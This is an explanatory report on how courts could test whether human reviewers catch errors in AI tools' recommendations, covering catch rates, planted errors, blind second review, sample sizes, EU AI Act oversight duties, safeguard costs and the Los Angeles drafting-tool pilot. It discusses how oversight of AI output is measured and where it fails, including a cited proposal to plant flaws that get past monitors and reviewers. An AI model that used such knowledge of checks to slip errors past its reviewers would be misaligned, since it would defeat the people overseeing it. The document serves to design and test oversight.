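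Courts have mostly used rules instead of testing their reviewers. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) found that the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI repeatedly call for error rates and independent testing that nobody has produced, and rely instead on training, checklists and human review.

The European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, raises the same problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist with items such as whether someone has warned the reviewer about trusting AI too much. Or researchers can watch reviewers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs. The checklist is much cheaper, but a court could pass it even if its reviewers caught no errors.

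### Why the override rate misleads

Ana and Ben, the two research attorneys in an earlier example, had the same override rate but very different catch rates. An override rate also doesn't show whether review reduces the number of errors. In this made-up example, two courts each receive 1,000 recommendations, 80 of them wrong.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 80 | 48 | 16 |
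| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 920 | 46 | 78 |
| Override rate | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Errors left after review | 78 | 142 |

The last row adds the wrong recommendations that reviewers missed to the correct ones they overturned, assuming that every false override leads to a wrong decision. Court A ends up with 78 errors, almost as many as the 80 it would have had without review. Court B's review adds 62 errors.

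Court A's review may still be worthwhile. It prevents 48 wrong acceptances and causes 46 wrong rejections, so it does more good than harm if a wrongful judgment against an absent debtor is worse than making a company file again. Court B's review prevents 16 wrong acceptances but causes 78 wrong rejections, so it does more good than harm only if a wrong acceptance is at least about five times as bad as a wrong rejection.

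Williams likewise notes that a high acceptance rate may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient. He recommends measuring how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Reviewers in Court A accept 95% of correct output and catch 60% of incorrect output, while those in Court B accept 92% and catch 20%.

### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

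Signal detection theory converts those two rates into the measures used earlier for mammograms: sensitivity (how well reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones) and the criterion (how much evidence they need before they reject). Here the catch rate is the hit rate, and the share of correct recommendations rejected is the false alarm rate. Court A has a sensitivity of about 1.9 and a criterion of 0.7, compared with 0.5 and 1.1 for Court B. A sensitivity of zero would mean that reviewers were no more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a correct one.

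As with Ben, telling Court B's reviewers to be more suspicious would not solve the problem. If they got no better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, then to catch 60% of errors they would also have to reject about 360 of the 920 correct recommendations, compared with 46 at Court A.

Nor is a high criterion always a mistake. When errors are rare, most suspicions are false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, gives the standard formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, a reviewer should reject when:

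strength of the evidence > (correct recommendations ÷ wrong ones) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

The strength of the evidence against a recommendation is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the recommendation were wrong than if it were right. If 920 recommendations are correct and 80 are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as overriding a correct recommendation, a reviewer should override only when the strength exceeds 11.5. If missing an error is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1.15, and a slight suspicion is enough. A court therefore has to decide how bad each mistake is before it can call its reviewers too lenient.

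Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this theory to people who oversee AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement rates can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar change in AI systems that audited recommendations containing planted errors. When these systems saw longer records of how a recommendation was produced, they rejected it more readily but were no better at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones. They did catch more errors, so a court that counted only those would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

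### Making the reference answers

All four tests compare reviewers' decisions with reference answers. A court could produce these answers as the Los Angeles team did, by giving three independent readers written guidelines and taking the majority vote. The readers should not see the tool's recommendation or the court's decision. Comparing the readers' answers also shows which requirements people interpret differently.

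Simple agreement rates can look better than they are. Worledge and colleagues found that two readers agreed on the charge-off balance 92% of the time. But most files satisfy the requirement, so two people who mostly ticked "satisfied" would agree often even if they barely read the file. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

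Here the agreement expected by chance was about 84%, so kappa was 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The highest kappa in the study was 0.77, for the debtor's address.

A majority vote corrects many individual mistakes. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Readers who follow the same guidelines and read the same blurred scan will make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure is probably lower.

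Even reference answers that are 97.2% accurate can distort the measured catch rate when wrong recommendations are uncommon. In Court A's 1,000 recommendations, they would mislabel about 26 of the 920 correct ones as wrong and correctly label about 78 of the 80 wrong ones. A quarter of the apparent errors would then be correct recommendations that reviewers were right to accept, and the measured catch rate would be about 46% instead of the true 60%. Before counting a miss, the court should therefore have someone recheck every file where the reviewer and the reference answer disagree. It should also recheck a sample of the files where they agree, because otherwise it would find only the reference mistakes that count against reviewers.

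Voting is the wrong remedy when readers agree on the facts but disagree about the law. For example, some Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, under which a file that passes today could fail. Williams recommends that a testing system allow more than one accepted set of answers. A court could have its judges choose one reading, or score the same decisions under both readings and publish both results.

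*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that some questions may have no stable answer when an oversight task involves fairness. This is less of a problem when reviewers check the date of a payment than when they judge whether a sentence is fair, so a court should start testing with questions that the case file can settle.

### Planted errors

Airports routinely test security officers with planted threats. Software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, then records whether the officer reports it. Many countries require this (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, EU rules require officers who catch too few planted threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. Officers at the European airport in that study caught an average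 of 88% of the planted threats. The mammography study described earlier similarly added known cancers to radiologists' normal work.

A court could run its own version on copies of closed files:

1. Choose files that already have reference answers, and run the tool on them.
2. Replace some correct recommendations with wrong ones. These should cover all four kinds of error in the imaginary debt file.
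3. Put the copies into reviewers' normal queues, with the usual layout and time limit.
4. Record every decision, including rejections of correct recommendations.
5. Show reviewers afterwards which errors they missed.

To plant a missed-evidence error, the court needs a file like the imaginary one, in which page 31 shows a payment and page 47 shows that it was returned. The court then writes a recommendation that cites only the original payment.

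This test measures how often reviewers catch each kind of error, without waiting for the tool to make enough mistakes on its own. It cannot show whether the same people would have caught the errors without the tool, and planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

Two recent studies outside law found that planted errors were easier to catch than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared real and planted bugs in the same 42 hardware designs, using twelve AI models as reviewers. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. One likely reason is that a planted bug changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in model-written code that looks right.

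*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on AI answers to database questions. Some checks stopped every planted error they were built to find, and others stopped 70% to 90%. Together, they stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model actually produced. The study did not test people, but a court's planted errors could well be easier to catch than real ones too, because an invented case name is simpler to write than a plausible misreading of a declaration.

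The mix of errors matters too. This example is made up:

| Kind of error | Planted | Caught | Share of the tool's real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 25 | 23 (92%) | 10% |
| Source does not support the claim | 25 | 19 (76%) | 30% |
| Missed evidence | 25 | 5 (20%) | 50% |
| Wrong conclusion from correct facts | 25 | 13 (52%) | 10% |

The reviewers caught 60 of the 100 planted errors. But if half of the tool's real errors are missed evidence, we would expect the reviewers to catch only about 47% of errors in normal work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in research papers. Its catch rates may also differ from those in normal work, because it sampled categories of error evenly without knowing how common each one is in real papers. All the systems struggled with errors of omission.

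The best source of realistic test errors is the tool itself. When a second review finds a wrong recommendation, the court can save it with the case file and later show both to reviewers who have never seen the case. This avoids guessing what the tool's mistakes look like, but it takes longer to set up and leaves out errors nobody has found.

Software companies have the same gap in testing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws in their own systems and count how many get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. It says that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers.

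### Aided reviewers, unaided reviewers and the tool alone

To find out whether the tool helps, a court also needs reviewers who work on the same files without it, as in the Los Angeles experiment. The court cannot tell from a catch rate of 60% alone. Each research attorney could use the tool on half of the files, with the halves swapped for the next attorney, so that differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out. The court can measure the tool's own accuracy without extra reviewing by comparing the tool's stored recommendations with the reference answers.

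The results also allow an estimate of how often the tool's wrong answers win people over. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method that compares people who received AI advice with a control group who did not:

acceptance rate = actual change in decisions ÷ change if everyone had followed the advice

Suppose 30% of unaided reviewers make the same mistake as the tool, and 45% of aided reviewers do. If every aided reviewer had followed the tool, the figure would have risen by 70 percentage points, to 100%. It rose by 15, so the tool misled about 21% (15/70) of the reviewers who would otherwise have avoided the mistake. A court can't tell from this calculation which reviewers were misled.

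This comparison gives the clearest evidence of over-reliance, but like the Los Angeles experiment, it covers only a short test on files that are not live.

### Random assignment in live work

A court can test the tool during daily work, as Dane County did, by showing reviewers the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that a court can do this even where the law requires a person to make the final decision. They have released free software for analyzing the results.

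The parties should not know whether the reviewer saw the recommendation, because they might act differently if they did. In a bail case, a defendant who learned about a high risk score might behave differently after release, and the experiment would then measure more than the effect on the judge.

Studies of default judgments avoid the selective labels problem of bail studies, because the evidence about the last payment stays in the file whatever the court decides. Independent readers can therefore work out the right answer for both accepted and rejected files.

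The court also has to choose whether to randomise files or attorneys. If it randomises files, attorneys may apply what they learn from the tool to files they review without it, which was also a risk in Dane County. Randomising attorneys largely removes this spillover, but a court with a dozen attorneys then has only a dozen units to compare. A compromise is to have each attorney alternate between weeks with and without the tool, though attorneys could still carry habits from one week to the next.

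Live trials need many files because serious errors are uncommon. If 4% of granted judgments are seriously defective, as the Los Angeles audit found, and the tool cuts that to 2%, the court would need about 1,140 granted judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. One independent reading of all 2,280 judgments, at 14.1 minutes each, would take about 536 hours.

This test gives the best evidence of what the tool does under real workloads, but it is a poor way to study rare kinds of error because the court has to wait for the tool to make them.

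### Blind second review of a sample

In a blind second review, someone reads a finished file from the beginning without knowing what the tool recommended or what the first reviewer decided. A reader who saw either answer might just confirm it. Lijo recommends auditing work the same way whether or not it was done with AI, after the worker has handed it over.

A sample of accepted recommendations shows how many errors got through, but the court also has to sample rejections to work out the catch rate. Suppose Court A's figures hold over a longer period, so that reviewers accept 9,060 of 10,000 recommendations and reject 940.

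1. The court draws 600 acceptances and 300 rejections at random.
2. Second readers find that 21 of the 600 acceptances (3.5%) were wrong. Applied to all 9,060, that is about 317 missed errors.
3. They find that 153 of the 300 rejections (51%) were right. Applied to all 940, that is about 479 errors caught.
4. The catch rate is 479 ÷ (479 + 317), or 60%.

The catch rate is uncertain mainly because it relies on 21 missed errors found in a sample of 600 acceptances. The true share of wrong acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 5.3%, which puts the catch rate between 50% and 70%. Uncertainty about the rejections would widen that range.

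The workload is manageable. Re-reviewing 2% of the 30,000 requests that Los Angeles may receive in a year means reading 600 files, which would take each reader about 141 hours at 14.1 minutes a file. Two readers would need 282 hours. A third would add up to 47 hours if the first two disagreed about something in a third of the files, a proportion estimated from the agreement rates in the Los Angeles study. The court could also use the sample to estimate how many faulty judgments it enters. If 600 granted judgments contained 24 with serious defects, the true rate would probably lie between 2.7% and 5.9%.

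Having a second reader check the same cases measures real errors in ordinary work and requires no deception. It doesn't show why a reviewer missed an error, or whether she would have caught it without the AI tool. It also misses any error that both readers make.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a loosely parallel example from medicine, in which an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans, software stores the diagnoses, and a senior radiologist audits them. The example illustrates how a hospital could organise oversight, but the paper gives no test results for it.

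### How many errors a test needs

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of wrong recommendations in the test, however many correct ones surround them:

wrong recommendations needed = 1.96² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ margin²

If the catch rate is near 60%, a court needs 93 wrong recommendations to estimate it with a margin of error of ten percentage points, and 369 for a margin of five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% and 75%, it needs about 150 wrong recommendations in each group.

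If the tool is wrong 8% of the time, a court would have to check about 1,160 recommendations to find 93 errors, or 166 files with seven requirements each. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the court would have to check about 1,330 files. Planted errors are therefore most useful for testing reviewers who work with an accurate tool.

A high catch rate on a small test can be imprecise. In Los Angeles, aided students caught 17 of the 18 defects in the amount requested, or 94%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 99%. Individual scores are even less certain. A research attorney who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 39% to 78%, so a court should not rank or discipline people based on one short test.

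The formula assumes that every error is an independent observation, which is untrue if a few reviewers supply most of them. The usual correction is to multiply the number needed by:

1 + (errors per reviewer − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how similar each reviewer's results are from one error to the next. If each reviewer is tested on ten errors and the correlation is 0.1, the court needs about 177 errors spread across 18 reviewers, instead of 93 errors. At that correlation, no number of errors would give a ten-point margin for reviewers in general if the court tested fewer than ten people. A court that tests all its reviewers and only wants to know how they perform doesn't have this problem, because it isn't generalising to anyone else.

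Ignoring links between observations can create false findings. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports in its full title that correcting for clusters "killed" its result on planted defects. The original analysis had treated 24 observations as independent.

### Separating citations, time and rare errors

As discussed earlier, cited sources, short deadlines and rare errors all seem to affect what reviewers catch, but existing studies mostly examine these one at a time and outside court. The following experiment, which nobody has run, illustrates how a court could vary all three.

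The court recruits 32 reviewers and gives each of them 72 closed files, with seven recommendations per file. For half of the files, the recommendations come with links and quotations. For the other half, they come with only an explanation, though the reviewer can still open the whole file. Within each half, the reviewer has four minutes each for 18 files and ten minutes each for the other 18.

The court has to vary the error rate between groups of reviewers, because reviewers learn what to expect from the files they have already seen. Sixteen reviewers receive 504 recommendations, of which 12 (2.4%) are wrong. The other 16 also receive 504, of which 60 (about 12%) are wrong, including the same 12. The court compares the groups only on the 12 errors they share, since otherwise one group might do better just because its errors were easier. The court also rotates the files, so that each shared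 error appears equally often with and without citations and under each time limit.

Each reviewer would need 8.4 hours, spread over at least two days, and the whole experiment would take about 270 hours plus training. It would produce 384 decisions on the shared errors, with 192 on each side of every comparison. The experiment could detect a difference of about 13 percentage points in the comparisons for citations and time. For rare errors, the difference would have to be about 19 points, because that comparison is between different reviewers.

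These made-up catch rates show what the court could learn:

| Errors | Citations | Four minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Shown | 60% | 75% |
| Common | Hidden | 50% | 55% |
| Rare | Shown | 45% | 65% |
| Rare | Hidden | 40% | 45% |

Citations raise the catch rate by an average of 7.5 points when reviewers have four minutes and by 20 points when they have ten. The 12.5-point difference between these effects could easily be due to chance in an experiment of this size. If the difference is real, adding links without allowing time to open them would lose much of their benefit. Measuring it as precisely as the effect of citations alone takes about four times as many observations. The court could use the first experiment to choose which combination to test in a larger one.

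The court should also record false overrides in every condition, and report missed evidence separately from errors that a citation can reveal.

### Protecting the people in the files

A court should plant errors in copies of closed files, never in live cases. A copy puts the parties at risk only if it leads to a court order. Drafts have reached the docket by mistake in Mississippi and New Jersey, so the software should make it impossible to issue an order from a test file.

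Second review involves live cases, and it will find people who lost when they should have won. It is best done before the court enters judgment, when a mistake is easy to correct. If the review comes later, the court needs to decide in advance who will tell the judge and the parties, and how it will correct the judgment. If a court found 24 faulty judgments and used them only as statistics, absent debtors would still have to pay money they may not owe.

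In a live trial, cases handled without the tool should still get at least the review they would have received before the trial. Withholding the tool is easy to defend while nobody knows whether it helps. The court should set dates for checking interim results and a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

Test files contain names, addresses and account records. Williams recommends strong confidentiality safeguards and notes that some users will want to run tests on their own equipment so the data never leaves the premises. Closed Los Angeles debt files are public records, but sealed and family cases would need more protection.

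### When reviewers know about the test

Reviewers who recognise a test file may check it more carefully than a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 images with planted threats. The officers judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. If officers learn to look for such flaws, their test scores will overstate how many real weapons they would find.

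Reviewers could recognize a court's test files by old dates, familiar parties or a recommendation in a slightly different style. After a trial run, the court can ask reviewers which files they thought were tests. If they guess better than chance, the files need more work.

Telling staff that tests take place, but not when, is fairer than testing them in secret. It may also make them more careful all year, which is good for litigants but means that the results no longer show how well staff review without tests. Frequent tests also increase the number of errors reviewers see. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time and the court plants one error in every 50 recommendations, reviewers will see errors three times as often as they would without the tests.

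Feedback during a test can distort a reviewer's next few answers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI agent, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer who has just learned of a miss may be unusually alert for a short time. A court can avoid this by holding feedback until the end of the test period.

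Blind second review checks for all these effects. If reviewers catch 85% of planted errors but only 60% of the errors in ordinary files, the planted errors were too easy or the reviewers knew which files were tests. The court should then rely on the 60% figure.

### Retesting after a model update

A catch rate describes particular reviewers using a particular version of a tool. Williams warns that AI models change continuously and may perform differently even under the same version name. The law also changes, so an unchanged tool can start giving outdated answers. Langer, Lazar and Baum say it remains unclear how often to repeat tests of human oversight, or whether each software update or change of staff should prompt a new test.

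A court can reduce the work involved by testing the tool before it tests the reviewers. The court keeps a set of files with reference answers, runs every new version of the tool on them and compares the errors by requirement and type. This takes almost no staff time once the answers exist. The vendor should not have access to the set, because it could then adjust the tool to do well on those files. The court also has to revise the reference answers when the law changes.

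After the AI tool is updated, the old catch rate is probably still a fair guide if the new version makes the same kinds of error at about the same rate. If the errors have changed, the court needs to test its reviewers again, even if the tool has become more accurate. For example, an update might cut wrong recommendations from 80 to 30 per 1,000, mostly by eliminating quotations that do not support the claim. The remaining errors are mainly cases where the tool missed evidence, and reviewers catch only 20% of them, compared with 60% of errors before the update. The court is better off because 24 errors per 1,000 recommendations now get past reviewers instead of 32, but reviewers stop only 6 instead of 48.

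The court should also retest when it has no reason to suspect a change, because a vendor may update a model without announcing it. Running the saved files every month would reveal a change in the tool, and a continuing second review of 2% of cases would slowly reveal a change in the reviewers. Los Angeles would re-read only about 50 files a month, with perhaps two serious defects among them, so a gradual decline in checking could take a year or more to detect. According to Lijo, a court needs about 300 audited files without a single error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%. Los Angeles would need six months to audit that many.

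## How should a court design the review step?

Rules on court AI usually require a person to check the output, but they rarely state how many errors that person has to catch. A court that adopts a tool therefore has to design its own check. The safeguards against the errors that are hardest to catch take the most staff time.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including many court tools, but these duties do not bind courts yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new date for court tools as 2 December 2027.

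Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies a tool must enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output, notice unexpected behaviour, reject or reverse any output, and stop the system. The company must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

The originally enacted text in the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the court as the tool's user. The court must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the tool to help make decisions about them. If the court has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the supplier and the authorities.

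Which court tools count as high-risk depends on what they do. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and the European Commission gives these examples for courts:

| What the tool does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a ruling or its reasoning | Yes |
| Drafts orders for undisputed debts from case data and templates | Yes |
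| Picks relevant precedents by analysing the facts of a case | Yes |
| Searches a case-law database by keyword or area of law | No |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence, without evaluating it | No |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions it seems to have missed | Exempt if it does not suggest the answers |

Going by these examples, a drafting tool such as Learned Hand would count as high-risk in Europe. The Los Angeles default judgment tool probably would too, because it applies legal requirements to the facts in a file.

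The classification doesn't depend on how hard an error is to catch. A program that only builds a chronology falls outside the oversight duties. But if it left out the returned payment on page 47 of the example debt file, the judge would have no citation to check and little reason to look further.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the supplier has to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the court, where the supplier doesn't control caseloads or working habits. The duty is also hard to enforce, because someone would have to prove that a reviewer was biased.

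Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to current research on how people use AI. According to the European Parliament, one standard had been published by October 2026, covering quality management in companies that supply AI systems. The others were still in development.

### Can judges be the overseers?

Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examined whether courts could rely on the judges who use an AI tool to oversee it, and concluded that the task is too big for those judges alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues for dedicated oversight bodies because judges may lack full control over the systems.

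Los Angeles has an example of that lack of control. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, told the news organisation CalMatters that until recently she had not known the court's new drafting tool might spread beyond civil cases. She explained that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations (*California judges are testing a new AI clerk*).

Individual judges also see too few cases to notice a change in the tool's accuracy. Suppose a judge receives 20 recommendations a week and the tool's error rate rises from 2% to 6%. The errors she receives would increase from about one every two and a half weeks to slightly more than one a week, and she would have to recognise every one of them to see the change. A team that pooled the results of 50 such judges would see errors rise from about 20 a week to 60.

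A central team is less likely to interfere with how judges decide cases if its powers are limited to the tool. It could test new versions, publish known weaknesses and withdraw the tool from use, while the judge alone decides whether to accept a recommendation in a particular case. The Act sets a similar limit on outside regulators, whose supervision must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities", according to the European Commission's *Article 74*.

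A setting in an AI tool can contain a legal judgment. Some Los Angeles judges, for example, favour a stricter reading of the hearsay rules for debt cases. If an administrator or vendor sets the tool to the lenient reading, every reviewer starts from that reading, although no judge has ruled on it. Judges should therefore approve the legal rules in the tool, and each judge should be free to depart from them.

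### American and British guidance

Guidance in the United States and Britain puts the responsibility on the individual user. The AI guidance from the judiciary of England and Wales, updated in 2025, makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name and tells them to check the accuracy of AI output before relying on it. It also advises against using AI to find new legal information that they can't verify independently.

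Interim guidance issued to American federal courts in July 2025 recommends that judges and staff independently verify all AI output, warns against delegating core judicial functions and encourages courts to write their own policies. In California, a statewide rule that took effect in September 2025 requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy telling users to take reasonable steps to verify the output. CalMatters found that most of the state's superior courts now have one.

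The British guidance is the most useful of the three for designing a review step because it addresses whether the judge can check the answer. In *Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging*, Smith, Howard and Edezhath (2026) also look at separate parts of the workflow and ask where a court can use a strong model without violating due process.

Neither these three sets of guidance nor the EU articles set a required catch rate for reviewers. "Reasonable steps" could mean opening one link or reading the whole file. A measurable standard might require reviewers to catch at least 70% of wrong findings about the last payment date while rejecting no more than 5% of correct ones. To show with reasonable confidence that they met the 70% requirement, a court's reviewers would need to catch about 80% of the errors in a test containing 93. Someone would still have to decide whether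 missing up to 30% of wrong findings is acceptable, which is a choice about how much harm to tolerate.

Judges can apply a general duty of review, with no numeric target, to any AI tool. A target based on easy planted errors could also make poor review look good. But a court that measures nothing can comply with its policy without knowing whether its reviewers catch any errors.

### Nine safeguards and what they cost

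The table estimates how much time nine safeguards would take at the Los Angeles court, assuming 30,000 default judgment requests a year and four minutes of review for each. At that volume, one extra minute per file would add 500 hours a year, a quarter of the current total. The two trials with working judges and the Los Angeles student experiment did not test any of these safeguards separately, so the table marks all nine as untested in courts.

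| Safeguard (all untested in courts) | Error it targets | Rough yearly cost | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist by requirement | A requirement that nobody checks, or a misapplied rule | Judges' time to agree on the wording | Both student groups in Los Angeles had one |
| Own view before the recommendation (last payment date only) | A wrong finding that sways the reviewer | 107 hours, plus time to compare answers | Mixed results with laypeople |
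| Source beside the claim | A source that does not support the claim | Mostly design work | A modest benefit in trivia questions |
| Automatic citation checks | Invented sources and quotations | 35 hours on false alarms | Part of the Los Angeles tool |
| Search for contrary evidence (every fifth file) | Missed evidence | 500 hours | No direct test |
| Reasons for accepting (last payment date only) | Acceptance without a real check | 167 hours | Mixed results on accountability |
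| Second reader (one file in ten) | Errors that one person overlooks | 200 hours | Students examining blood cells |
| Ten minutes per file instead of four | Checks skipped for lack of time | 3,000 hours | Pathologists with a countdown |
| Rule for suspending the tool | Repeated errors after a change | 43 hours of lost savings per month of suspension | No direct test |

The hours are rough estimates based on assumptions, for example that the students' time savings would carry over to research attorneys, that software wrongly flags 1% of findings, and that writing a reason takes 20 seconds.

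A court should start with automatic citation checks. They cost little, and a person adds almost nothing by confirming that a volume number exists. The software should run them before anyone reads the draft and again on the final text, because edits can introduce new errors. The filing system should reject any order that lacks a named reviewer's approval, which could have kept the early drafts in Mississippi and New Jersey from being filed.

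The screen should show the source with enough of the surrounding page to make it understandable, including any column headings. Showing the whole table takes up more space, but many reviewers would not click to open it if it were hidden.

A checklist works better if reviewers have to write down facts instead of ticking boxes. A reviewer can tick "last payment date proved" without looking at anything. If she has to enter the date, the page and the paragraph of the declaration that covers it, she must find all three or copy them from the tool. The form can also list rules, such as the one on unsworn attachments, that she would need to catch a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts. Most of the work comes at the start, when judges have to agree on what counts as proof.

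### Forming a view and giving reasons

Having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation is meant to stop a wrong recommendation from shaping how they read the evidence. In the experiments on order described earlier, a wrong rating distorted people's later judgments, but those who judged first did not clearly make better final decisions. Using this safeguard on every requirement would also lose the court most of the time the tool saves.

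Having reviewers write their own answer before they see the tool's makes more sense for a few questions where the tool is often wrong, such as the last payment date. The court could also use the records to find cases of over-reliance, where a reviewer first writes "not proved", changes it to "proved" after seeing the tool's answer, and a later audit finds that "not proved" was right.

A court can also reverse the order by having the judge draft the decision first and the software then list facts in the file that the draft doesn't address. This keeps the software from influencing the judge's first view and helps with missed evidence, but it saves no drafting time. The European Commission treats this design as exempt. Because the exemption also removes the oversight duties, the court would have to test for itself whether the list is complete.

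Requiring reasons for accepting a recommendation evens out the work of accepting and rejecting. Without this requirement, a research attorney may only have to click a button to accept a request, but if she rejects it, someone has to explain the defect to the company. A tired reviewer with a slight doubt therefore saves time by accepting.

A useful reason is short and specific, such as "payment on page 31, cleared, covered by paragraph 4 of the declaration". Reviewers may soon start pasting in the tool's own explanation, which would lengthen the record without any extra checking. The court can compare the reasons with the tool's text to see how often this happens. It should require reasons for only one or two important findings, since writing them for all seven would take more than a minute per file even at ten seconds each.

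### Searching, second readers and caseloads

A search for contrary evidence is the only one of the nine aimed directly at missed evidence. But fully searching every file would take 2,500 hours a year, more than the whole review takes now. The court could instead search a sample of files, or run the software search described earlier on all of them.

A weaker search of every file can be better than a thorough search of a few. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on every fifth file and finds 90% of the pages in it that contradict the AI's recommendation. Across all files, that is 18% of such pages. If software can find 60% of them and the reviewer spends one minute per file looking at what it found, the court catches up to 60% in the same amount of reviewer time. These rates are invented for illustration. The software should show the pages without a conclusion, so that the reviewer doesn't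 receive a second recommendation to follow.

Letting either of two independent readers reject a recommendation catches more errors, but it also rejects more correct recommendations. If each reader catches 60% of wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of correct ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would catch 84% of the wrong ones but also reject almost 10% of the correct ones. A judge could settle the cases where they disagree, which would prevent many of the mistaken rejections but take more time.

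The EU Act requires a second reviewer only for biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, and not for court orders. Article 14 normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Judge Wingate's chambers in Mississippi voluntarily adopted a second review after the error involving fabricated plaintiffs, but it has not published any results.

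Caseload limits take the most staff time of the safeguards listed here. Spending ten minutes on each of the 30,000 requests would take 5,000 hours a year instead of 2,000. Without more staff, the court could review only 12,000 requests, and companies with valid claims would wait. A limit also doesn't guarantee better checking. The students in Los Angeles left much of their time unused, so a limit should come with a task to fill the time, such as searching for contrary evidence.

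### When to suspend the tool

A rule for suspending the tool protects people only if the court writes it before anything goes wrong, because afterwards staff who depend on the tool have a reason to treat each error as an exception. Article 26 includes a duty to suspend but sets no numerical threshold for it.

A court might re-read 50 granted judgments a month, normally find serious defects in 4% of them, or about two, and suspend the tool whenever it finds six or more. If the defect rate stayed at 4%, chance alone would lead to a suspension in about 1.4% of months, or once in roughly six years. If the rate tripled, the court would find six or more defective judgments in about 56% of months, so it would probably act within two months. With a threshold of four, it would catch the problem sooner but would suspend the tool needlessly in about one month in seven.

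The court should stop using the tool immediately after some events. If an invented case gets through the automatic check, for example, the check has failed and other drafts may contain the same error. The court also needs to know which files the faulty version handled so someone can review them again.

### The Learned Hand pilot

The Los Angeles court is testing a drafting tool from Learned Hand under a contract worth about $314,000. CalMatters reports that the pilot began in February 2026, while some other reports put the start a month later. Six judges and their research attorneys mainly use the tool to do research, summarise motions and help with tentative rulings, according to David Slayton, the court's executive officer. Neighbouring Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement that lets seven attorneys use the tool, but not to draft tentative rulings.

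The product combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company advertises citation verification, but that could mean checking that a cited source exists, that it is quoted accurately, or that it supports the claim. A court should ask the company which of these checks the software performs and how often each fails.

Learned Hand also says that it tests for accuracy and bias. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, told CalMatters that software has an advantage over human judges because people can test it, and that they have tested his. The company had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilot in May 2026, so outsiders could not assess either claim.

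Judges remain responsible for the decision, and court leaders have said that AI will not replace their discretion. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether a judge has to open the cited cases, form a view first or record any reasons. The court says it evaluates the tool every quarter against what it expects of law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research and sound analysis. These expectations are sensible, but the court gave no pass mark. The evaluation, as described, tests only the tool, so it would not show whether judges catch the tool's mistakes.

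The court's statements about live cases are hard to reconcile. Slayton described judges using the tool to help with tentative rulings, but a spokesperson said that testing involves motions that judges have already decided, separate from live cases. The contract allows live testing, and both Los Angeles and Riverside refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew about tests on their cases.

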